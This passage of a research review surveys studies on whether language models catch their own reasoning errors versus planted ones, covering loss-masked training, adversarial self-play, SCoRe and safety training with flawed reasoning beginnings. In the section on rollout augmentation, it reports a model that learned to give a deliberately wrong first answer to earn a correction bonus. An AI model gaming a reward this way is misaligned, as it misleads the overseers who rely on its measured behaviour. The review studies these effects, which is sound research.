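A given token is equally surprising whoever wrote it, but a model mostly makes errors to which it gave a high probability. In the earlier invented example, the chance of an error was 0.01 on easy steps and 0.4 on hard ones. Suppose that each step has only one likely wrong value, and that an experimenter uses that value at randomly chosen steps. It has a surprise of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61$ nats on an easy step and $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ nats on a hard one, so the average surprise of the injected errors is

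$$0.9 \times 4.61 + 0.1 \times 0.92 \approx 4.2 \text{ nats}$$

Hard steps account for 82% of the model's own errors, so their average surprise is

$$0.18 \times 4.61 + 0.82 \times 0.92 \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

An experimenter who chose less likely wrong values would make the difference larger.

The hypothesis fits several results. Gemma accepted its own wrong answers more often than any of the wrong answers supplied to it, and the models that Phan and colleagues tested recovered silently from planted errors far more often than from their own. The hypothesis also has a plausible mechanism, since a surprising token raises the model's uncertainty about what comes next, which could make a correction more likely. But low-surprise errors also tend to occur on steps that are hard for the model, so difficulty could produce the same pattern.

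Other evidence counts against surprise as the main cue. Among Gemma's own wrong answers, the probability it had assigned to an answer didn't help predict whether it would reject that answer (AUROC 0.48), though Gemma always gave its most likely answer, which limited how much surprise could vary. The non-reasoning models in Tsui's benchmark failed to correct most of the GSM8K errors planted in their own turn, even though another model had written those errors. QwQ recovered less often when the text before the error came from LLaMA, which should have made that text less familiar. Surprise may make a correction more likely in some models, but it evidently isn't enough to start one.

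Researchers could use G. and Lindsey's steering method to separate surprise from difficulty. They could reduce a model's internal signal of surprise while it processes a planted error, leaving the text and the problem unchanged. If the model then recovered less often, its resistance would depend at least partly on surprise, which its own errors seldom cause.

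## Whether training on injected errors helps with a model's own

If resisting injected errors and catching one's own are one skill, practice on injected errors should also make a model better at catching its own. The results of two training studies seem to conflict on this. Wu and colleagues taught small models to correct injected errors, but the models caught far fewer natural ones. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had each model inject errors in one role and recover from them in another. They report that the models also became better at correcting their own wrong answers.

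### Supervised correction of planted errors

Wu and colleagues borrowed their method from self-driving cars. A car that learns only from examples of correct driving can drift towards the edge of its lane, because it never learns how to get back. Engineers dealt with this by randomly shifting the camera's viewpoint during training and teaching the car to steer back to the centre.

Wu and colleagues tried the same with reasoning, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They left 80% of the training traces intact. In each of the others, they picked one to four steps at random and replaced each with three lines: a wrong version of the step, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. In the pencil problem, the step would become "240 + 168 = 398", followed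 by "Ah! I made a mistake" and "240 + 168 = 408".

Supervised training normally makes every part of an example more likely, which here would teach the model to make errors as well as to correct them. Loss masking prevents this. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in a planted error and 1 for the other tokens in the trace. The model still gets the error as context and learns what to write after it, but it isn't trained to write the error itself.

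Wu and colleagues compared each model trained on planted errors with a version trained only on clean traces. Training on planted errors improved accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, it improved accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

The models were good at catching the errors they had trained on, but worse at catching their siblings' natural errors. In Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma's recognition rate fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen's fell less, from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. Qwen could also already do multiplication well, judging by its sibling, which solved 92% of the problems, compared with 2% for Llama's sibling.

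The natural errors all came from the siblings, so they are a close but imperfect substitute for the tested model's own. If training on planted errors had stopped the tested model from making some kinds of mistake, this test would still include them.

When Qwen failed to correct a multiplication error, it wrote the same error again in a quarter of cases. Out of 100 natural errors, it recognised 78 and corrected 40. It therefore repeated 15 of the 60 it failed to correct, but it had recognised 38 of those 60. So Wu and colleagues can't be right about Qwen on multiplication when they write elsewhere that the models almost always repeated an error they recognised but couldn't fix.

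Even so, the repeated errors show that a model can learn to write the admission without learning to redo the step differently. More random sampling made little difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that one part of the model may compute a step while another checks it, and that training never taught the model to use the result of the check.

### Matching the errors without matching their location

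Wu and colleagues used multiplication to test whether this was because the planted errors didn't resemble natural ones. They took 100 faulty traces from each sibling, cut them just before the first wrong step, and drew 10,000 wrong steps from their error generator at that point. The sibling's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the generator produced the exact error in more than 15% of its draws.

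They conclude that the models had learned to correct planted errors but not errors that arise from their own working in a particular context. The check supports this for Gemma on multiplication, where recognition fell from 83% to 20% despite almost complete coverage. The check covered only multiplication, so it can't explain the largest fall, from 94% to 8%, which was on Sudoku.

The check also started from the step where the sibling had gone wrong, so it showed that the generator could produce the right kind of error at that step, but not that training had often put errors on such steps. Wu and colleagues chose locations at random, so most planted errors probably fell on easy steps. By the selection argument, this alone could cause a large fall in recognition. They did try more complex ways of choosing locations, which they don't describe, but saw no improvement.

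They could have separated the two explanations with what they already had, by placing the generator's other errors at the steps where the sibling failed and testing whether the models caught them. If the models missed these errors too, the likely cause would be the difficulty of the step. If the models caught them, natural errors would have to be harder to catch for some other reason.

### A corrupting role and a recovering role

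Li and colleagues' method, GASP, uses one model in two roles and starts from problems the model solves in four out of four attempts. A program keeps the beginning of one of the model's correct traces and selects the next stretch, about a tenth of the whole trace. In the corrupting role, the model rewrites that stretch so it still reads naturally but contains a false statement. In the recovering role, the same model continues from the altered trace under its ordinary instructions, with no warning to look for errors.

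Only the final answer $a$ determines the rewards. If $a^*$ is the correct answer,

$$R_{\text{recover}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{corrupt}} = 1 - R_{\text{recover}}$$

Training alternates between the roles, so the planted errors should become harder to handle as the model gets better at recovering.

The updates use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score, or advantage, depends on how its reward compares with those of the other attempts in its group:

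$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If each attempt recovers with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. Li and colleagues used groups of 64, so if $p$ is 0.001, only about 6% of groups contain a success.

Recovery was reportedly too rare at first for this kind of training to work well. But before training, the models recovered on 12% to 15% of the test problems. If the chance of recovery were 12% on every problem, nearly all groups of 64 attempts would include a success. The shortage must therefore come from problems on which the chance was far below average, or from the harder problems used in training.

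To make recovery more common, Li and colleagues added what they call repair guidance. The model sees the correct and altered stretches side by side and writes a short repair, usually one to four sentences, phrased as if it had seen only the altered version. Training then makes that repair more likely when the model really does see only the altered version:

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \ln p(\text{repair} \mid \text{problem, beginning, altered stretch})$$

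The weight $\lambda$ is small (0.04 or 0.07) and shrinks to zero by the end of training. In this part of GASP, the model imitates itself. This requires a correct version of the altered stretch, which is available because the model solved the problem before the corruption. It wouldn't be available for a problem the model can't solve.

On the problems that Qwen3-8B reliably solved, self-play raised recoverability from 14.7% to 44.4% without the guidance and to 98.7% with it. With repairs written by GPT-5 instead, recoverability reached 66.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to GPT-5's repairs being less likely under Qwen3-8B's own probabilities. Doubling a repair's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 makes it appear much more often, but doubling it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 hardly changes how often it appears.

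The source of the errors mattered much less. In a version of the test that included problems the models didn't reliably solve, Qwen3-8B reached 85.7% after training on its own errors and 83.0% after training on GPT-5's errors. With GPT-5's repairs, it reached only 46.4%. The other three models showed the same pattern. Learning to recover therefore seems to depend more on a model practising its own way of repairing errors than on where the errors come from.

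### Recovery and self-revision on different scales

These are the percentages before and after GASP. GPT-5 wrote the planted errors used in the recoverability test.

| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | Recoverability | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7 → 70.3 | 12.4 → 95.6 | 0.2 → 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9 → 72.4 | 14.3 → 98.6 | 0.2 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 → 82.9 | 13.8 → 98.2 | 2.3 → 9.3 |
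| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 93.7 | 14.7 → 98.7 | 4.2 → 10.7 |

The last row's gains, 84 points with injected errors and 6.5 with the model's own, are not directly comparable because the tests use opposite kinds of problem. The recoverability test uses the clean-solved subset, where the model gave the right answer in all four undisturbed attempts, so even a model that scores 100% has only recovered its undisturbed performance. The self-revision test uses problems the model has just failed, and it may be unable to solve some of them however well it checks its work. The highest score it could reach on that test is unknown and probably well below 100%.

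Training also changes which problems a model fails. Before GASP, Qwen3-8B failed 15.1% of the GSM8K problems and corrected 4.2% of those failures, or 0.63% of all problems. Afterwards it failed 6.3% and corrected 10.7% of those failures, or 0.67% of all problems. Its correction rate more than doubled, but it corrected almost the same number of answers. The remaining failures were presumably harder, though, so this could still reflect better correction. For the other three models, the share of all problems corrected rose from at most 0.5% to between 1.6% and 2.3%.

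The self-revision prompt leaves out much of the work of catching one's own error. It tells the model that its previous solution is incorrect and asks it to identify the mistakes, so the model doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong. The solution also appears in the user's turn. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often the model would get a failed problem right by starting again. A second attempt should usually succeed more than 0.2% of the time, so something other than a lack of self-correction may have held the two smallest models back at first.

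The improvement on undisturbed problems could be better evidence that GASP helps with a model's own errors. If a model catches a slip during its first attempt, the attempt counts as a right answer and the slip never reaches the self-revision test. But a model would also improve on these problems if it made fewer slips to begin with.

The gains in ordinary accuracy and self-revision could also come from any additional training. Li and colleagues compared GASP with self-play without guidance, guidance from GPT-5, a corrupting role that didn't learn, and GPT-5 in the corrupting role. They didn't compare it with an equally long run of reinforcement learning on problems without planted errors, so their results don't show that the planted errors caused the gains.

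### Starting from wrong beginnings

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, ran the missing comparison with a similar method. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 128 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems and selected the 2,147 that it solved between 121 and 127 times. For each, they took one of the rare wrong traces and cut it off at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. They then trained the model to finish the problem from there. The researchers had saved these errors from the model's own attempts and put them back into its turn.

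Cutting the traces this way makes easy problems useful for training again. A model learns most from GRPO when rewards vary within a group. If the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.22 when the model succeeds 95% of the time and 0.5 when it succeeds half the time.

Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on five sets of undisturbed mathematics problems. They also had each model continue from the first 30% of its own wrong traces, on 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed:

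| Training | Undisturbed accuracy (%) | Points lost after a wrong beginning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 12.0 |
| The 2,147 problems, undisturbed | 40.7 | 13.1 |
| An equal number of medium-difficulty problems, undisturbed | 44.0 | 16.9 |
| The 2,147 problems, from wrong beginnings | 44.5 | 6.5 |

Practice on the same problems without the wrong beginnings produced almost no gain, so the wrong beginnings caused the gain. But ordinary training on medium-difficulty problems raised accuracy on undisturbed problems nearly as much, even though it made the model worse at recovering from a wrong beginning. The wrong beginnings may therefore have raised that accuracy mainly by making practice harder. Training with them also improved recovery, but higher accuracy on undisturbed problems can't be taken as evidence of that improvement.

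The starting scores for GASP also look surprisingly low compared with this study's. Kim and colleagues measured 83.5% for the untrained model on MATH-500, while Li and colleagues report 58.7% for the same model on GSM8K, a much easier set. Li and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens during training. If they used the same limit in testing, some of the gain from GASP may have come from learning to finish within it.

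In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared wrong beginnings from different sources. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to solve competition problems by continuing from part of a wrong solution by a much weaker model. For each problem, the training program lengthened the wrong beginning when the model was recovering easily and shortened it when the model was struggling. The models were trained only on what they wrote after the beginning.

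With ordinary GRPO, the smaller model averaged 39.6% accuracy on five sets of undisturbed problems and the larger one 43.0%. Training on injected errors raised these averages to 42.2% and 44.9%, while training on correct beginnings from the weak model lowered them to 36.6% and 39.6%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models benefit from learning to recover. But correct beginnings also make the problems easier, so difficulty could again explain the contrast.

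Xu and colleagues then tried other beginnings with the smaller model. Wrong solutions that the model itself had written before training gave an average of 40.7%, and random tokens gave 40.5%. Random tokens contain no mistaken reasoning to detect, yet they produced about a third of the gain that the weak model's errors did. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or so may not be reliable.

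The model's own errors were the hardest to overcome at first. When Xu and colleagues always started the model from the first fifth of a wrong solution, its own errors lowered its success rate by an average of 14.9 points over the course of training, compared with 6.9 for the weak model's errors. But this effect soon faded, and late in training its own errors lowered the rate by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the weak model's. A model's old errors can therefore only temporarily substitute for its current ones, because the model changes as it learns. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' model stopped improving after 600 updates, and a fresh set of its own wrong traces raised its average accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 45.0%.

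### Flawed starting thoughts in safety training

The best evidence that training on injected errors helps on tasks without them comes from work on safety, where faulty reasoning leads towards a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method they call RECAP to train two of DeepSeek's reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems.

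For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the model's reasoning began with up to 500 words from another model. These words leaned towards complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. To earn a high reward, the model had to change course. Peng and colleagues compared this with the same reinforcement learning on the same requests without the flawed beginnings. The safety scores are percentages of responses judged safe:

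| Test | 8B, without flawed beginnings | 8B, RECAP | 14B, without flawed beginnings | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a flawed beginning | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| The same requests, undisturbed | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Disguised harmful requests, undisturbed | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500, undisturbed (accuracy) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The third row matters most because the researchers put nothing into the models' reasoning in that test. The models trained with flawed beginnings still gave safe answers about 14 to 16 points more often, and they didn't refuse more harmless requests. In mathematics, where no training problem had a flawed beginning, the differences were only about a point.

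When Peng and colleagues supplied flawed beginnings for every harmful request during training, the model ended up less safe than when they did so for an intermediate proportion, apparently because it never practised starting safely by itself. Supplying safe beginnings was worse than supplying none, since the model could get the reward by following them.

On one set of requests with no injected reasoning, 74.2% of the RECAP model's responses contained some self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. This suggests that the habit of checking carried over to the model's own reasoning. But Peng and colleagues don't report how often the model began to reason unsafely and then corrected itself, rather than reasoning safely from the start. Recognising a harmful request is also a different task from finding a wrong step in a calculation, such as 240 + 168 = 398. The models may have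 learned to look again at the request, which wouldn't help them find arithmetic errors.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, obtained similar results by imitation. A stronger model rewrote 1,000 examples of sound reasoning about safety, adding a flawed step towards compliance or refusal and then a correction. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Zhu's team used no loss masking, so their models also learned to write the flawed steps.

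AdvChain is best compared with STAR-1, the set of uninterrupted examples that supplied its harmful requests. When the researchers altered a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning to lean towards compliance, it gave harmful answers 54.7% of the time after training on STAR-1 and 9.3% after AdvChain. When they left its reasoning alone, the rates were 17.3% and 9.0% on disguised harmful requests, and 8.0% and 4.5% on undisguised ones. On undisguised requests, a 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with AdvChain than with STAR-1. AdvChain's benefit thus extended to unaltered reasoning, but it was much smaller there.

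### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree less when compared on the same measure. On undisturbed Sudoku, Wu and colleagues' training raised the accuracy of two models by about 10 points, a larger gain than Kim and colleagues or Xu and colleagues found in mathematics, although a narrow task leaves more room for specialised training to help. Wu and colleagues' title refers to a failure to recognise natural errors, which the three studies of reinforcement learning in mathematics didn't measure. Li and colleagues told the model that its answer was wrong, and the other two studies counted correct final answers, so a model could make all the gains they report and still fail Wu and colleagues' test.

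Even so, reinforcement learning may teach something that imitation doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* tested 361 ways of corrupting the example solutions used for supervised training before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.6% to as low as 13.8% after the supervised stage, but reinforcement learning consistently raised it to about 60%. A model that had first seen eight short, incorrect solutions reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after correct ones and 35.0% with no examples. Accuracy after the supervised stage was almost unrelated to final accuracy. The study concludes that imitation mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works.

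This fits with models learning to write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeating the mistake. Reinforcement learning after the supervised training might have turned the phrase into a useful check, but Wu and colleagues didn't use it. Imitation can't be the whole problem, though, because it worked for AdvChain and produced most of GASP's improvement in recovery. In GASP, the model imitated repairs written in its own words, whereas Wu and colleagues supplied a fixed sentence followed by the correct step.

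Reinforcement learning also gives a model practice on its own errors, even when the first error is planted. The model writes the rest of the trace after the altered part. It may make new mistakes, and it gets the reward only if it avoids or corrects them. That practice alone could improve how the model handles its own errors, without any transfer from the planted one. In Wu and colleagues' training, by contrast, the model never wrote its own continuation. SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning to a model's own first answers, uses no planted errors.

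Earlier training is a more plausible explanation for the different results than model size. Wu and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, as did two of the models that improved with GASP. But the models trained with GASP already wrote long reasoning traces and sometimes checked them, so GASP could strengthen an existing habit. Wu and colleagues' models were not reasoning models, and related models showed no ability to correct errors.

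The remaining possibility is that training on injected errors makes models check more in general, without making them better at telling right steps from wrong ones. In GASP, every trace given to the recovering role contained a planted error, so a model could have earned the same reward by distrusting whatever it had just read and redoing the work as by finding the mistake. Responses averaged 1,843 tokens during training with Xu and colleagues' method, compared with 974 with ordinary GRPO. RECAP also increased reflection on requests where no reasoning had been injected.

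Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30% of one of its own correct traces. The untrained model's accuracy rose by 20.0 points, to 70.3%. The model trained on wrong beginnings was better at abandoning them, but its accuracy rose by only 12.1 points when it was given a correct beginning, to 65.5%.

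## What reinforcement learning on a model's own errors teaches

A saved set of a model's errors goes out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by using the errors the model makes during training. This may teach the model to make fewer errors, notice more of them, or repair more of those it notices.

Suppose a model answers each problem twice, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of first and second answers that are right. Then

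$$a_2 = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,n\,r - a_1 s$$

Here $n$ is the chance that the model notices a wrong answer, $r$ the chance that it then repairs it, and $s$ the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one. If a study reports only $a_2$, we can't separate these. If it also records which answers changed, we can calculate $s$ and the product $nr$, but not $n$ and $r$ individually. Even $nr$ is only approximate, since a model can also fix an answer by solving the problem again.

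### Practice on saved errors

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with supervised training. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems twice. Between attempts, they told the model that there might be an error in its solution, using the same wording whether or not there was one. In a method called Pair-SFT, they paired the model's wrong solutions with right ones to the same problems, and fine-tuned the model to write the right solution after the wrong one.

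They then tracked how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts: a fixed set it wrote before training and a fresh set it wrote as training went on. The model got better at correcting the fixed attempts, though only slightly on problems outside the training set, and substantially worse at correcting the fresh ones. Both sets carried the same label and came from versions of the same model, so a small difference in origin was apparently enough to affect correction. Kumar and colleagues call this distribution shift.

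The final scores on 500 test problems fit this account less well. After Pair-SFT, the model fixed its own wrong answers on 5.4% of the problems, compared with 4.6% before.

The contrast is clearer in programming. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing PaLM 2's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the model had to correct its own programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it fixed 13 of 76 failures before Pair-SFT and only 7 of 72 afterwards. The change of problems may account for some of the difference, because PaLM 2's programs came from the same collection of exercises as the training data and HumanEval did not.

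### How SCoRe prevents collapse

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes the mismatch, but if the reward depends on the second answer, a model can earn it by getting the first answer right and repeating it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as learning to correct errors. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, scores on both attempts rose but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer, which they call "behaviour collapse".

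Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write:

$$\max_\theta \; E\left[\, r_2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The reward $r_2$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for its first attempt at problem $x$ have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, the model can increase its reward only by improving the second.

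In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus for progress, which makes its total

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a value that later researchers used, the reward for the second attempt is 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

These are the results on the 500 test problems, as percentages of all problems. STaR is supervised training on the model's own successful corrections.

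| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with added pairs of right solutions | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The fourth row shows a complete collapse, in which no second answer differed from the first in whether it was right. SCoRe avoided this, but on these problems it mostly taught the model when to keep its first answer. Of the 23.0 points it added to second answers, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers, 7.4 from better first answers and only 1.2 from additional repairs. The model fixed 29 of its 200 wrong answers after training, compared with 23 of 237 before, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same training, $s$ fell from 30% to 2%.

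SCoRe helped more with repair in programming. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 25 of its 78 failed first attempts on HumanEval, up from 13 of 76 before training, though its first attempts did not improve.

The published examples don't show whether the model noticed its errors. One problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, got 24, and correctly answered 3, without ever mentioning the faulty step.

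Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts gave the best first answers, with 61.8% right, but accuracy fell to 59.4% on the second attempt, so making fewer errors at first didn't bring better correction.

### When a bonus rewards a bad start

Rewarding improvement gives a model an incentive to get its first answer wrong. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, observed this in a model that answers questions about images. The model wrote two attempts in one response, separated by a marker. Correcting a wrong first answer earned a reward of 1, and keeping a right one earned 0.75. After about 200 training updates, the model began to reason correctly, deliberately give a wrong answer, and then correct it.

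Without such a bonus, training had very few corrections to reward. When Ding and colleagues added "Wait" after the answers of a model already trained by reinforcement learning, it fixed wrong answers on only 0.3% of the problems. They therefore recombined responses. From eight two-part responses to a problem, they made 64 pairs of first and second attempts, then chose 16 with equal numbers of successes and failures, favouring pairs that went from wrong to right. They first trained the model only on the second attempt. Later they also trained it on the first, except where a wrong answer came before a right one, so that training never reinforced the wrong answer.

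With the recombined pairs, accuracy averaged 71.7% over seven sets of problems, compared with 67.4% without them and 70.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 fresh responses per problem. But in most of these pairs, the model had written the second solution after a different first attempt. The pairs can therefore teach a model to start again after a wrong answer, though they give it little practice in finding the wrong step.

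*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to turn charts into code, using the same order of training: first on second attempts, then on both attempts. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), the model practises on its most recent failed tool calls, with several recovery attempts for each. Using recent failures avoids outdated errors, but the model also gets feedback on what failed, so it doesn't have to notice the error itself.

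### Training only the judgement

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly trained a Qwen2.5 model to notice its own errors. At each update, the model solved a batch of mathematics problems and a program marked the answers. The model then judged its own solutions and earned a reward only for correct judgements. Half of these solutions were right and half wrong, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. The researchers left out problems on which every attempt failed, so the model practised on errors it could sometimes avoid.

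They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on solving the same problems. The first two results columns give average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The others give accuracy at judging solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
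|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge their own solutions made all three models better at judging solutions written by others, as the one-skill view predicts. But the largest model scored only 0.7 points higher after training to judge than after training to solve. The scores also combine results on correct and incorrect solutions, so they don't show whether the models caught more errors or rejected fewer correct solutions.

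Chen and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred to injected errors. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the openings of solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models continued from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer considerably more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve barely improved. Since the two kinds of training produced similar accuracy on problems without inserted mistakes, better problem-solving is unlikely to explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that learning to notice one's own errors helps with injected ones, although it is based only on final answers.

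The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think the judging model learned to check only when something seemed wrong. Training on judgements may instead have made its writing shorter in general.

*$V_1$* (2026) combines the two kinds of training by having a model solve problems and compare pairs of its own solutions. The model's first attempts improved more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the model compares two wrong solutions, it may start producing empty or trivially wrong answers that are easy to judge, so the training uses only pairs with at least one correct solution.

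### Rewarding a useful reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, rewarded a model's explanations of its own failures. When the model failed a task, it was told so, wrote a short reflection on what went wrong and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, only the words of the reflection earned a reward. The tasks were choosing the right software function and inputs, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

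The models got a second try only after a failure, so the share of failures they repaired can be calculated from their scores with one try and with two. Before training, Qwen2-7B got 66.4% of function calls right on the first try and 69.4% with a second, so it repaired 9% of its failures. After training, the scores were 72.2% and 77.3%, and it repaired 18%. The repair rate rose in all ten combinations of model and task. However, the experiment did not include second tries without a reflection, some of which would also have succeeded.

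More surprisingly, the models' first attempts also improved, although the training never rewarded them. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-try accuracy rose from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that better reflections improve reasoning in general. Their other tests don't support this, since scores on ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions hardly changed. The models probably learned something about the particular task.

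The method can separate fewer errors from more repairs. It can't measure noticing, because the checker does that for the model.

Whether a model learns to correct its errors also depends on how well it could reason before training. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained models to solve problems in Korean and then gave them 200 of their earlier wrong solutions. Reinforcement learning didn't lead models to correct their mistakes if they started without enough reasoning ability in Korean.

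### Better first answers

Most reasoning models are never trained specifically to correct errors, yet they often keep working after reaching an answer. *First Try Matters* measured what the extra work adds, using 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models. Another model marked each point where a trace reached a possible answer, and human readers agreed with 94% of the markings in a sample.

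More than 90% of the reflections kept the same answer or restated a right answer in an equivalent form, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Work after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The paper also compared two models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to set these gains beside those from training on correction. The figures are percentage points of all problems:

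| Training and test | Total gain | Better first answers | More repairs | Fewer right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, mathematics | 23.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| SCoRe, HumanEval | 7.9 | −1.3 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Rewarded reflection, Qwen2-7B, function calls | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 | not possible |
| Rewarded reflection, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 34.8 | 28.9 | 5.9 | not possible |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 7B, mathematics | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 in all | included at left |
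| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 32B, mathematics | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 in all | included at left |

Better first answers leave fewer errors to repair, so the repair column somewhat understates any improvement in repair. The last two rows have a more serious limitation. If a model writes "240 + 168 = 398", notices the slip and changes it to 408 before giving an answer, it has corrected its own error, but *First Try Matters* counts this as a better first answer. The paper's finding that models rarely overturn a finished answer therefore doesn't show that they rarely correct a step along the way.

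The same limitation applies to its training experiment, which used two kinds of Qwen3-8B traces for the same problems. In one kind, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer and later corrected it. In the other, it gave only right answers. Llama 3.1 8B's chance of moving from a wrong answer to a right one at the next step was 5.3% after training on only the traces with corrections and 5.0% after training on only the traces without them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 3.6% and 4.1%. Imitating corrections therefore gave these models no measurable advantage in correcting wrong answers.

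### Fewer errors without a clearer signal

Researchers can use a model's internal signals to measure noticing separately. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints of ordinary reinforcement learning, as its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At each checkpoint, they planted arithmetic errors in traces for problems the model had solved and trained probes to tell the altered traces from the originals.

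The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for one kind of error, with no clear trend, and was just as stable for the other two. The model made fewer errors without developing a clearer internal signal of them. But its accuracy improved by only 3.3 points, and the probes were tested only on planted errors, so the signal for the model's own errors could have changed.

A model can also learn to better use a signal it already has. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" became a better sign of a planted error after reinforcement learning, and *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports stronger recovery from corrupted steps. Both results could occur without the signal itself becoming clearer.

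### Avoiding errors and recovering from them

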